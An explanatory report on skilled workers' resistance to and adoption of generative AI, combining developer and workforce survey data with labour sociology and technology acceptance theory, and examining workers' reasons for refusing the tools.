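# Skilled workers and generative AI: how professionals move from opposition to use

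## What resistance and adoption mean, and where both stand

Generative AI produces text, code, images, audio or video on request. Most people first encountered it as a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which answers typed questions in ordinary language. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot suggest the next lines of a program as a programmer types. The newest kind is the agent, which takes an instruction and carries out many steps by itself. A coding agent such as Claude Code reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Agents spread quickly. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large yearly survey of developers. According to its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), 31% of respondents used agents in 2025, and 59% did in a smaller survey in April 2026.

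This report covers workers who make their living from a trained skill and the judgement to apply it: programmers, mathematicians, writers, artists, teachers and clinicians. They usually have some say in how they do their work, and they can tell good output from bad in their own field. Many of them opposed generative AI when it arrived, and many now use it. For example, an art teacher in Riverside, California, uses Google's Gemini in her high-school classroom (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), though her use of it doesn't necessarily mean she approves of it.

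### Use and approval

Whether someone uses a tool and whether they approve of it are separate questions, and people who write about AI at work often answer one with evidence about the other. Crossing the two gives four combinations:

- Willing use. Most developers who work with AI every day belong here: 71% of daily users viewed it favourably in 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).
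- Approval without use. Some people would like the tool and cannot have it. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 28% of those who answered agreed that their company's IT or security rules kept them from using agents, and presumably some of them wanted to.
- Refusal, meaning deliberate non-use by someone who could use the tool. Picture a lawyer who tries a chatbot for legal research, finds invented cases in the answer and goes back to the usual databases.
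- Reluctant use, meaning regular use by someone who still objects. Picture an illustrator who believes that the makers of image generators stole artists' work to train them, and who makes rough drafts with one anyway because clients now expect drafts within a day.

Adoption requires both initial use, when a worker first tries a tool, and retention, when the worker keeps using it. Counting everyone who has ever tried AI therefore overstates adoption.

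The illustrator uses AI while opposing it, so she does not fit a simple account in which opponents change their minds and then adopt the tool. A poll on use would correctly count her as an adopter, and a poll on opinion would correctly count her as an opponent. It is hard to tell how many people are like her, but the developer surveys give a minimum. In 2025 about 20% of respondents held an unfavourable view of AI tools, while only 16% neither used them nor planned to. Even if all of that 16% held an unfavourable view, roughly 4% of respondents were using the tools, or planning to, despite disliking them. The same subtraction gives about 7% among people learning to code. The true shares are probably higher, since some people who stay away from AI have no strong feelings about it.

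### Forms of resistance

Resistance covers any act or stance by which workers oppose, avoid, limit or set conditions on a tool, not only refusal to use it. Some forms are much easier for an outsider to see than others.

Quiet non-use is the least visible form of resistance: a worker carries on as before and tells nobody. Minimal compliance comes next, where a worker opens the tool just often enough to satisfy a manager. Cawley (2026) reported in *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* that many developers use AI for this purpose, and that most fear losing their job if they do not use it. In public argument, workers state their objections in essays, talks and open letters. In a professional ban, a journal, competition or association forbids the tool, and one person's scruple becomes a rule for everybody in the field. Workers who bargain, usually through a union, offer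 to accept the tool on terms such as consent, credit or pay. A strike is the most visible form, and the most expensive for the people who take part.

This ordering matters when interpreting statistics, because a survey of use counts minimal compliance as adoption. Conversely, workers who conceal their use from colleagues, managers, clients or audiences make a workplace look more resistant than it is.

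Resistance can also be limited to particular tasks, so the same programmer can use AI for some work and refuse it for other work. In the 2025 developer survey, 76% of respondents did not plan to use AI for deploying and monitoring software, the stage at which mistakes reach customers, while 29% did not plan to use it for writing code. Use still differed by task in the 2026 survey, in which 67% of developers working with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

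### How many American workers use AI, and why others do not

The best figures on the workforce as a whole come from Gallup, which recruits its panel by random sampling. It surveyed 23,717 US employees between 4 and 19 February 2026. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that half used AI in their job at least a few times a year. 28% used it at least a few times a week, which Gallup calls frequent use, including 13% who used it daily.

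Gallup has since run two more waves. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) puts any use at 52% in the second quarter, frequent use at 30% and daily use at 15%. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page shows 53%, 32% and 16% by August. A year earlier, in August 2025, Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reported 45%, 23% and 10%. So frequent users went from about half of all users to three-fifths in twelve months. Much of the change is in how often people use AI, which a yes-or-no question would miss.

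AI use varies widely by industry and rank. In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and 8% to 17% in the seven other industries that Gallup tracks. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* found in the February data that, in organisations that make AI tools available, 67% of leaders are frequent users, compared with 46% of individual contributors. Gallup attributes this gap to leaders spending more of their day on writing, planning and analysis, where the tools fit easily. This also means that the people who set AI policy tend to know the tools from a different kind of work than those who must follow the policy.

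The same article gives figures on why some employees don't use AI. The figures cover only employees whose organisation makes AI available, so they come fairly close to measuring refusal in the strict sense. But the respondents come from every kind of job, skilled or not.

| Reason given | Non-users | Infrequent users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
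| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Sanders (2026), reporting the poll for the Associated Press, wrote that many non-users prefer to work without AI. Gallup words the top answer more mildly, as a preference for going on as before, which could reflect anything from principle to habit. This answer does little to distinguish non-users from infrequent users, since more than a third of infrequent users also gave it. Ethical objections and doubts about usefulness separate the two groups much better, with gaps of 18 and 17 points. Some of the 39% who say AI cannot do much for them may be right, as Gallup acknowledges.

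In the ethics row, 25% of infrequent users say they are ethically opposed to using generative AI. They don't use it regularly enough to meet the definition of reluctant use above, but they show that people may still use the technology despite an ethical objection.

Frequent AI use is also associated with conditions at work. In these organisations, 78% of employees who strongly agree that their manager actively supports AI are frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest. Among those who strongly agree that AI fits the systems they already work with, 88% are frequent users, compared with 55% of the rest. Gallup takes this to mean that managers and workflow drive adoption. That is plausible, but one survey cannot show it, because people who like AI may also be more likely to call their manager supportive and their software well integrated.

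### What the developer surveys show

Programmers took up generative AI earlier than most, and Stack Overflow has surveyed them about it every year since 2023. That year, 44% used AI tools and 77% viewed them favourably, according to *Hype or not?* (2023). The *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and the 2025 edition continue the series. The 2026 opinion figures come from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), and the 2026 rate of use comes from *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by Ardan Labs, a software training company.

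| Year | Use AI tools | View them favourably | Trust the output | Distrust the output | Who answered on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | 42% | – | users and people planning to use |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% | 30% | users |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% | 46% | nearly all respondents |
| 2026 | 83% | 62% | new question | new question | unclear |

The last column of the table is a reason to doubt that trust fell. The usual reading is that it did, while use rose. Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* is typical of the coverage in 2025.

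In 2024 some 37,600 respondents said they used AI tools and 37,302 answered the question on trust, so Stack Overflow evidently put that question only to users. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question on use and 33,244 the one on trust, so the trust question now included non-users. If every non-user in 2025 (21.5% of respondents) distrusted the output, which is the limiting case, then 42% of users trusted it and 31% distrusted it, almost the same shares as in 2024. The fall in favourable views also shrinks when the same group is compared, because the 2024 question on attitudes went only to people who used the tools or planned to. If nobody outside that group was favourable in 2025, the share within it was 71%, against 72% the year before.

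The limiting case is surely too strong, because some non-users must have had no opinion. The more such non-users there were, the further users' own trust must have fallen. Some decline is therefore likely, but the data do not support a collapse. Much of the trust gap may consist of people who had disliked the tools all along but whom nobody had asked before.

The 2026 figures have the reverse problem. Stack Overflow changed its question about trust, so the increase it called huge, from 31% to 87% of respondents with some trust in AI output, does not compare like with like. The new answers are mostly conditional: 48% trust the output when they can easily verify it, 16% trust it for low-risk tasks only, and 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. A developer who chose "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could truthfully choose one of the first two answers in 2026 and be counted as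 trusting. Non-users may also have skipped the question again. About 17% of respondents use no AI tool, yet only 74 of the 14,304 people who answered chose the option for those who are unsure or do not use AI. Nearly the same number answered the question on attitudes, so the small rise in favourable views, from 60% to 62%, is not reliable either.

Use has grown, though by exactly how much is less certain. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the survey question on use was reworded in 2026, and that respondents choose to take part and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. Recruiting this way risks a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people in a study differ systematically from those left out. The problem may be getting worse. Around 65,000 people took the survey in 2024,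 about 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026, and in the latest edition 64% said they visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions. Developers who now put all their questions to an AI have little reason to see the survey, in which case it would understate use.

Differences within the profession are modest but fairly consistent. In 2025, 17% of developers with more than ten years' experience neither used AI tools nor planned to, compared with 12% of those in their first five years. In 2023, data scientists and web developers were ahead of hardware engineers and embedded-device programmers in adopting AI tools. That year, at least 70% of professional developers in Poland, India and Brazil used AI tools or planned to, while in Britain, France and Germany at least 36% had no such plans. Stack Overflow suggested that expected regulation and company bans held developers back, but it did not test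 this, and Poland would fall under the same EU rules as France.

Use has grown in every wave of both surveys, but the evidence on approval is too patchy to show that objections declined as use grew. Some objections were about quality, which better tools can resolve. Others concern ethics, the wish to keep doing the work oneself, or the risk of losing the job. In the US, 18% of employees think AI or automation is at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years. These objections probably don't all give way for the same reason. An account of adoption therefore needs to explain which ones give way, under what pressure, and what remains of them in people who now use the tools every day.

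## How labour sociology and technology adoption research study the shift

Two research traditions try to explain why workers who object to a new tool end up using it. Labour sociologists ask who controls the work, and what a machine or a manager takes away from the people who do it. Adoption researchers, many of them in business schools, ask what makes a person start and keep using a system. Both traditions are decades older than generative AI and developed through studies of lathes, assembly lines, hospital scanners and office software. They define resistance differently, so they disagree about what would end it.

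### Labour sociology: who controls the work

Much of the modern debate goes back to *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, a coppersmith and steelworker who became a publisher. His subject was deskilling, the loss of skill, or of the need for it, when a machine or a new division of labour takes over part of a craft. His main example was the work of Frederick Taylor, an engineer who set out to make management scientific. A machinist in 1880 started from a drawing and decided for himself how to cut the metal. Taylor identified twelve variables in that decision, such as the hardness of the metal and the speed of the lathe, and spent 26 years on experiments that cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He turned the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for each job. His machinists then had to follow instructions worked out with it, regardless of their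 own experience.

Braverman saw three steps in this. Management first collects the knowledge that workers carry in their heads. It then moves planning into a separate office, which Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. Finally, it uses its monopoly of knowledge to dictate how workers do each task and how long they take. This gives managers control and also saves them money. Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when men of "smaller calibre", and therefore cheaper, ran almost all the machines. Braverman expected the same split within mental work, so his argument covers illustrators and programmers as well as machinists.

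On this account, workers resist a loss of control by quitting, holding back output or joining a union, and persuasion has little to do with how the resistance ends. Braverman's example is the Ford Motor Company, which introduced the assembly line in stages up to January 1914. Workers disliked it and could still find less mechanised jobs nearby, so they left. Staff turnover reached 380% in 1913, and late that year Ford had to hire 963 people to add 100 to its workforce. Early in 1914 the company announced a wage of five dollars a day, more than twice the old rate. Competition then forced the other car makers to adopt the assembly line, and the less mechanised jobs disappeared. Workers now turned up for the line, but Braverman thought they did so reluctantly, and that their hostility persisted and resurfaced when jobs were plentiful or employers pushed too hard.

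Braverman deliberately left out what workers think, partly because he distrusted questionnaires. In several American polls, up to 90% of people had placed themselves in the middle class, until one researcher added "working class" to the options and it became the most popular answer. Braverman concluded that the earlier results reflected the pollsters' own categories. His caution about surveys is fair, but by leaving out workers' views, his theory gives no way to distinguish a worker who has accepted the machine from one who is waiting for a better job.

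The sociologist Michael Burawoy thought the omission was fatal. In *Between Marxist Orthodoxy and Critical Theory*, he argued that employers need at least some consent from workers, and that nobody can explain this consent without studying how workers experience their jobs. He also complained that Braverman treated resistance as if it had no effect on the direction or speed of change. Braverman's account depends on employers wanting to separate planning from doing, having the power to do it, and profiting from it. Burawoy pointed out that each of these conditions had sometimes not been met. He also noted that British workers, who had unions before mechanisation, kept more control over the shop floor than American workers, who mostly unionised afterwards.

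Burawoy (1982), in *Manufacturing Consent*, based his explanation of workers' consent on ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago factory. He asked why workers worked as hard as they did, whereas sociologists had usually asked why they did not work harder. The factory set production quotas, and meeting them became what Burawoy (2012), in *Manufacturing Consent revisited*, calls a "game of making out". People accept a game's rules while they play it, and Burawoy saw that acceptance as consent. Whatever she thinks of a coding agent, a programmer who tries to complete more tasks with it this week than last is playing the same kind of game.

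Under Michael Burawoy's theory, resistance should fade when a job gives workers something to win and some freedom in how to win it. In the Social Science Space interview *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace*, he linked this way of organising work to advanced capitalism, particularly where unions were strong. His theory is harder to apply to freelancers, who have no shop floor and usually no union.

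Andrew Abbott focused on rival occupations rather than employers. In his 1988 book *The System of Professions*, he argued that a profession depends on its jurisdiction, its recognised claim to be the one that does a certain kind of work. Professions press these claims in the workplace, before the public and in law, and a new technology can upset them by making a task easy enough for outsiders. In this account, professionals who resist a technology are defending their jurisdiction. In the eventual settlement, the profession may keep the whole task, give up part of it, supervise the people who now do it, or retreat to an advisory role. A profession with a strong body of abstract knowledge can also redefine its task to include the new tool, as librarians eventually did with internet search. Because Abbott's theory deals with whole occupations, it is hard to use it to explain why two members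 of the same profession react differently.

In a much smaller-scale study, published in 1986, Stephen Barley observed the radiology departments of two Massachusetts hospitals as they started to use the same type of CT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Traditionally, the radiologists, who are doctors, gave the orders, and technologists ran the equipment. In one hospital, some technologists understood the new scans better than the radiologists did and ended up discreetly teaching them. After a number of embarrassing exchanges, the radiologists kept away from the scanner and left routine decisions to the technologists. In the other hospital, the radiologists kept giving orders for much longer. Barley concluded that people could renegotiate their status when the scanner was introduced, and that the result depended on what the radiologists and technologists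 each knew when it arrived.

A researcher could use Barley's method to study resistance, though it was not his topic, by looking for small acts such as a doctor overruling a technologist or taking over the controls. The resistance would fade once the new order of status became routine. However, unlike a CT scanner, which creates work for both doctors and technologists, an image generator may take work away from illustrators.

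### Adoption research: what makes a person use a system

Fred Davis set out the technology acceptance model in a 1989 paper that founded this line of research. He argued that use depends mainly on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how much a person thinks a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use is how free of effort they expect it to be. He developed questionnaire items for both and tested them on 152 users of four computer programs. Usefulness was more strongly correlated with use than ease was, which suggests that people will put up with an awkward program if it helps them enough. Davis suspected that ease matters largely because it makes a system more useful.

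Resistance appears in Davis's model only as low scores and non-use. It ends when the tool gets better or easier to use, or when users come to believe it has. Davis had in mind employees who would earn raises and bonuses for good performance. His model does not account for a tool that improves an illustrator's output but also lowers the price clients will pay for it.

In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh, Davis and two colleagues merged this model with seven others into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology. Three factors shape a person's intention to use a system: expected performance, expected effort, and social influence, which is the belief that people who matter think one should use it. Facilitating conditions, such as training and technical help, affect use directly. The strength of these links depends on age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary. Social influence,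 for instance, hardly mattered unless employers required use. The theory allows for pressure, but workers who give in to it and enthusiasts both count as adopters.

People may also reject a tool they agree is better. Hee-Woong Kim and Atreyi Kankanhalli examined this in a 2009 survey of employees whose organisation was introducing a new information system. They defined resistance as opposition to the change, rather than just low use of the system. In their account, employees weigh the benefits of switching against its drawbacks, including the time needed to learn the new system and the loss of their mastery of the old one.

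Suppose a new program would save a layout artist three hours a week, but she needs 60 hours to get back to her old speed. She recovers that time after 20 weeks, so she has good reason to resist if she expects the company to replace the program again before then. In the survey, resistance was higher where switching costs were higher, and lower where the organisation gave more support. Resistance should fade as switching costs fall. However, this explanation works best for temporary costs. Practice does not weaken an objection to how a company trained its model.

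In a 2005 study of three hospitals that were introducing computer systems for patient records, Liette Lapointe and Suzanne Rivard examined how individual complaints become group resistance. At first, each doctor judges the system by its effect on her own routine and objects, if at all, to slow screens or extra typing. Then an event, such as managers siding with nurses in a dispute over who has to enter prescriptions, makes doctors feel that they are losing ground as a group. They begin to object to the system's effect on their standing. If managers insist, the doctors may turn against the people promoting the system, and apathy can grow into open revolt.

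The timing of concessions therefore matters. A faster screen might have settled the dispute in its first month but would do little in its sixth. Lapointe and Rivard come closest in this tradition to the concerns of labour sociology because they treat power as part of the explanation. However, each of their cases involves one employer and one official project, while generative AI often reaches workers through their own phones. They explain how opposition builds but not how use spreads. Other researchers study the spread of use with threshold models, in which each person starts using the technology once enough colleagues have.

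### An illustrator told to use an image generator

A hypothetical staff illustrator at a school textbook publisher has until now turned authors' descriptions into finished pictures. Her manager tells her that from next month an image generator will produce the first drafts and she will correct them. She objects that the drafts are poor, that the generator's makers used artists' work without asking, and that composing the picture was the part of the job she liked. Labour sociology and technology adoption research lead to different predictions about what would change her behaviour or her mind.

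| What happens next | Adoption research | Labour sociology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The drafts improve until they need little correction | She resists less, because the tool is more useful | She uses it more and may resent it more, because it now does more of the composing |
| The publisher offers training and two months of lighter deadlines | She resists less, because switching costs her less | Little changes, unless the training gives some decisions back to her |
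| Every other textbook publisher adopts a generator | She feels more pressure to use it and comes to intend to | She can no longer leave for a hand-drawing job, so she complies and still objects |
| She wins the right to write the prompts, reject drafts and sign the pictures | She resists less only if this makes the tool more useful or easier | She may accept the tool, because she has kept the planning |
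| The publisher makes the tool optional | She keeps using it if she finds it useful | She goes back to composing her own pictures |

In several of these cases, labour sociology and technology adoption research both predict that the worker will use the generator, so usage statistics would not show which is right. Their predictions differ on what she thinks while using it and what she does once she is free to stop. Making the generator optional would be a good test, but few employers will do that just after paying for it.

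The labour sociologists would not all agree either. Braverman would expect the publisher to end up with a cheaper illustrator, or with none. Abbott would watch whether the marketing department starts making its own pictures. Burawoy would look for a game, perhaps a daily count of approved pages, that gets the illustrator to work hard at a job she disapproves of. Neither field accounts well for her complaint about consent. Davis and Venkatesh have no variable for it, and Braverman left workers' moral views out of his study.

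### Is non-use a defect?

Critics accuse adoption researchers of treating non-use as a fault to correct. Braverman made an early version of this charge against industrial psychologists, who, he wrote, took the organisation of work as given and studied how to fit workers to it. He quoted Hugo Münsterberg, whose 1912 book outlined the field, as saying that the psychologist need not worry about whether the ends of commerce and industry are the best ones.

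In *Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles* (2026), Yang, Öge and colleagues make the milder criticism that models like those of Davis and Venkatesh explain adoption by individual beliefs and give too little weight to the institutions and disciplines that shape those beliefs. In the summer of 2025, they surveyed 272 staff volunteers at a British university about the main barriers to using generative AI.

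That question rests on the same assumption as the models. The listed barriers included a preference for traditional teaching methods and concern about AI replacing the human side of teaching. These are reasons for not wanting the tool, but the analysis treats them as obstacles to using it. Some respondents used the free-text box to reject the premise. The largest group of similar answers, 21 in all, came from people who opposed bringing generative AI into their teaching, at least one of whom supported a ban. The next largest, with 20 answers, came from staff annoyed that the university authorised only Microsoft's Copilot when they thought rival products were better. The reported barriers therefore included both opposition to AI and demand for better AI.

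The survey is less convincing on the influence of institutions. The odds of choosing an institutional barrier over a cultural one were 2.2 times as high for administrative and other support staff as for academics. But even by the highest estimates Yang and colleagues report, job role accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the kind of barrier people chose, and discipline for about 1%. The study compared only two groups of disciplines, science and technology and all others, so a finer division might explain more.

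Adoption researchers can reply that they describe behaviour and do not recommend it. If a tool is useless, users will rate it as useless, and Davis's model correctly predicts that they will not use it. Kim and Kankanhalli's reluctant employee may have weighed the gains and losses correctly. Lapointe and Rivard explained doctors' resistance by the threats the doctors perceived and did not suggest that they were irrational.

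This defends the models well as predictions, but is a weaker defence of choosing use as the outcome to explain. In such a study, illustrators who refuse to use an image generator until they win a say over it get the same score as illustrators who never had the training. Kim and Kankanhalli also named their approach after "status quo bias", which suggests that resistance is a mistake before anyone has checked whether it is. Labour sociologists have the opposite problem. Braverman described acceptance as habituation, so his theory does not easily explain a programmer who simply enjoys using her coding agent.

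### Telling a change of mind from a change of staff

Suppose that a company has 100 workers, of whom 40 oppose generative AI. Ten of the opponents leave over a year, and the company replaces them with ten people who already use it and have no objection. A second survey then finds 30 opponents. Opposition has fallen by a quarter although nobody changed their mind. What a researcher reports depends on whom she counts:

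| Who is counted | Opponents at the start | Opponents a year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone employed at the time | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Only those who stayed all year | 30 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
| All the original workers, wherever they now work | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

A careless researcher can still draw the wrong conclusion when surveying the same workers twice. If 40 of 100 workers oppose AI in the first survey and 10 of those opponents can't be reached for the second, comparing all 100 with the remaining 90 shows opposition falling from 40% to 33%, even though nobody has changed their mind. The total can also stay the same when people do change their minds. If all 100 respond again, and 15 opponents come to accept AI while 15 users turn against it, both surveys find 40 opponents.

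Repeated surveys of different people, like Stack Overflow's, are good for measuring how common use or opposition is at a given date, but they are poor at explaining why it changed. Seeing how individuals change requires going back to the same people, as Vella and Blincoe (2026) did with professional software engineers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*. They received 158 usable responses in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, with 95 people in both waves.

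These engineers' use of AI barely changed, with 57% using it daily in the first wave and 61% in the second. In both waves, 84% said that AI had made them more productive, and nobody in the matched group moved to a negative view of its effect on productivity. Yet the share of the matched group who said that AI had worsened the speed of feedback, mental effort or their ability to concentrate without interruption rose from 14% to 27%. Concentration was the most common complaint. The individual declines in ratings for mental effort and concentration were not statistically significant, though ratings for feedback did improve. The share of engineers whose chief concern was whether they could maintain the code later rose from 3% to 19%.

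Use and perceived usefulness held steady in this study, so an adoption researcher would find little to explain. A labour sociologist would be more interested in the engineers who got more done but liked the work less. The study cannot show whether the engineers' approval of the tools rose or fell, because Vella and Blincoe asked for first impressions in October and, in April, asked how disappointed people would be to lose the tools.

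The panel also covers only people who were using AI, so it excludes anyone who had already tried it and given up. Two-fifths of the first group did not return a usable second questionnaire. Vella and Blincoe point out that engineers who had come to dislike AI may have been less interested in answering questions about it. If so, the true decline in experience was steeper.

The comparison between waves also leaves out people who started using AI assistants after the first wave, because it requires answers from both waves. In October, 15 respondents used no AI assistant. Vella and Blincoe set their answers aside but invited them to the second wave. Six of the 101 people in that wave had not qualified for the first, so they presumably came from these 15. If so, six people started using an assistant within half a year, a change that a study of adoption would want to examine.

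Interviews can reveal reasons that a five-point scale misses. For *Evolving Perceptions and Attitudes to Adopting Generative AI in Professional Settings*, Zhi, Zhao and colleagues interviewed the same 32 senior leaders at three Chinese hospitals by telephone in August 2024 and February 2025. The number who could correctly describe generative AI and give examples of it rose from 17 to 29. All 32 supported its use in professional work both times, but some became more willing to spend the hospital's money on it. One director thought in August that it was too early to commit hospital resources, but by February was talking to a company about installing DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Another had doubted that such an investment would help their career, but later took part in building a model for traditional Chinese medicine.

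The leaders credited their own trials of the tools, reports from other hospitals and the sudden fame of DeepSeek. One feared that the hospital would fall behind if it did nothing. These explanations are plausible, but Zhi and colleagues collected no direct evidence on how much DeepSeek or government backing had contributed. They also recruited the leaders through the first author's professional network, and people may be more eager to sound up to date when talking to someone they know. The summary's phrase "initial reluctance" can mislead, because the reluctance concerned budgets. The sample contained no opponents, so the study cannot show how opponents change their minds. All 32 participants were in management, and a nurse or junior doctor who has to work with the system might give a different account.

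Usage logs record behaviour that workers may forget, or under-report for fear of looking lazy or incompetent. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of logs from JetBrains programming software, covering 400 users of the company's AI assistant and 400 non-users. Users' typing grew by an average of 587 characters a month, against 75 for non-users, and their deletions grew by 102 a month, against about 8. Users also returned to the programming window from other windows increasingly often, while non-users did so less. In a separate survey of 62 developers who had used AI for coding, 53% said that it had not changed how often they switched between tasks. People may be poor judges of such habits, although the survey and the logs covered different people and measured slightly different things.

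The way Sergeyuk and colleagues chose their two groups limits the study's value for research on resistance. Their users had all used the assistant every month from April to October 2024, so anybody who tried it and stopped was excluded. Their non-users had never used that assistant, but some may have used ChatGPT in a browser all day. A log also looks the same whether a developer refuses AI on principle, has no interest in it or works for a company that forbids it. People who take up a new tool early may be busier to begin with, and two years of data do not remove that selection effect.

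Experiments deal with that last problem by assigning the tool at random, so that eager and hostile workers are spread roughly evenly across both groups. This makes an experiment the best way to find out whether trying a tool changes a person's opinion of it. Vella and Blincoe cite one randomised trial that compared developers' beliefs before and after they got access to a coding assistant. It lasted three weeks, and its researchers recommended that later studies last six months to a year. An experiment cannot easily reproduce a shrinking job market or a rival who works twice as fast, so it may miss the pressures that labour sociologists care about most. It also needs people who are willing to work without AI if assigned to, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that many developers no longer were.

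First-person essays and talks about how a worker changed their mind often have detail that other research designs lack. The writer can name the project, the week and the first objection they dropped. But the writers are self-selected, and a programmer who has just come round to coding agents has more of a story to publish than one who tried an agent for an afternoon and went back to her old editor. Writers also remember events in a neater order than they happened, and anyone who now sells AI training has a reason to make their earlier doubts look foolish. A single account is enough to show that a person can drop a particular objection, and in what circumstances, but not how many people with the same objection had the same experience and kept objecting.

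## Why skilled workers refuse generative AI

Skilled workers who refuse generative AI mostly give one or more of five reasons:

1. The output is poor, or takes too long to check.
2. The tool takes over the part of the work that builds skill and gives satisfaction.
3. It threatens jobs, pay or the training of juniors.
4. Its makers used other people's work without consent, or it does some other harm.
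5. The professional is still answerable for whatever the tool produces.

The same worker often has several of these reasons for refusing at once. They are worth separating because a more accurate tool might resolve the first without affecting the fourth.

Shata (2025), in *Opting Out of AI*, found most of them within a single profession. In 2024 she surveyed 294 teachers of social sciences and humanities at two mid-sized public universities in the US. A third of them (33.6%, or 99 people) did not use generative AI. She sorted their written explanations into five themes, which overlap with the list above without matching it one to one:

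- *Not ready, not now.* They did not know enough about the tools, or had no time to learn.
- *No perceived value.* They saw no need for AI, or thought its results were bad.
- *Identity in tension.* They wanted their work to be their own, and wanted students and colleagues to see it that way.
- *Threat to human intelligence.* They thought AI devalued human creativity and thought, and that companies would use it to take from authors and artists and replace them.
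- *Future fears and present risks.* They worried about privacy, copyright, fabricated results and the badly paid workers who screen disturbing material for AI companies.

Shata also asked users and non-users how much each problem on a list concerned them. The table gives the share who called each problem a major concern.

| Concern | Users | Non-users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of originality | 43% | 73% |
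| Copyright | 47% | 62% |
| Plagiarism | 55% | 69% |
| Accountability | 54% | 67% |
| Losing their job | 8% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 61% | 58% |

Users worried about accuracy as much as non-users did, so doubts about accuracy cannot explain much of the difference between them. The two groups differed far more in their concern about originality. Shata concluded that users were more concerned overall because their average score was higher (1.94 against 1.77). However, her percentages produce those averages only if 1 means a major concern and 4 means none, so non-users were more concerned, as she had originally predicted.

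### Poor output and the time it takes to check

Skilled workers who object to the quality of AI output object both to its mistakes and to the work of finding them. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 868 scientists who write code for their research, nearly all in the US. They asked those who had never tried AI coding tools, or had given them up, to explain why. Of the 210 written answers, 40 cited unreliable output and 41 said the tools saved no time. One scientist wasted hours because ChatGPT had written a call to a function that did not exist.

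Suppose a scientist needs 30 minutes to write a short program. A chatbot drafts it in 2 minutes and she spends 20 checking the draft, so she saves 8 minutes if the draft is sound. If one draft in three is unusable and she has to write the program herself, using the chatbot takes 32 minutes on average, and she is right not to use it. If only one draft in five is unusable, the average falls to 28 minutes, and she should use it. A fairly small improvement in the tool can therefore make it worth using for someone who had good reason to refuse it.

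Changing to a different product can have the same effect. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) describes a Danish software company with 1,200 employees. In early 2025 the company gave its staff GitHub Copilot, but dropped it three months later because engineers were unhappy with its code quality. The company moved to Claude Code and Claude Desktop, and within a year some engineers were handing whole tasks to these tools.

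But many people use generative AI despite its poor output. For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals chosen partly because they used AI often, including a radiologist, an accountant and an animator. They also complained that the output was generic, missed the context of their work and took extra effort to make usable.

*Relief or displacement* (Dangol, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off, based on interviews with 22 teachers in a large US school district that had encouraged staff to try AI. Most of the teachers used it, so the interviews are better evidence on why users hold back than on why others abstain. Their reluctance came from lack of time, the stigma of "cheating", a preference for established methods, and concern about environmental damage. Time and quality were hard to separate. One teacher gave up on a task when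 she had to keep rewriting the prompt. Another had to describe graphs in words before the AI could write test questions about them, and then edited the questions heavily.

### Losing the part of the work that people value

Ethics and self-reliance were the most common reasons scientists gave for avoiding AI, ahead of unreliable code. Each appeared in 45 of the 210 answers. The scientists who cited self-reliance wanted to understand their own code and thought they would learn less if AI wrote it. Nine more said that they enjoyed programming and did not want to hand it over. A teacher in the US school district expressed the worry this way: "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?"

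The Danish study has the most detail on this kind of loss, and its evidence comes from people who use the tools. Alami and colleagues interviewed 21 employees about a year after the company began promoting AI. They identified five "psychological costs" and counted how many people in each role mentioned each one.

| Cost | What people described | Engineers (of 10) | Testers (of 3) | Architects (of 3) | Senior managers (of 5) |
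| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty distress | Not knowing which skills and routines would last | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Accountability anxiety | Having to vouch for work they had not produced | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cognitive load intensification | The mental effort of checking and justifying output | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Craft identity disruption | No longer being someone who writes code | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
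| Meaning and satisfaction erosion | Less pride and pleasure in the work | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The engineers suffered most, and Alami and colleagues suggest this is because AI now does what engineers regard as the core of their job. One engineer said he had gone from being someone who wrote code to someone who prompted an AI and read the result. Testers already spent their time evaluating software, and one said she really liked working with AI. With three testers and three architects, the comparison between roles is only suggestive.

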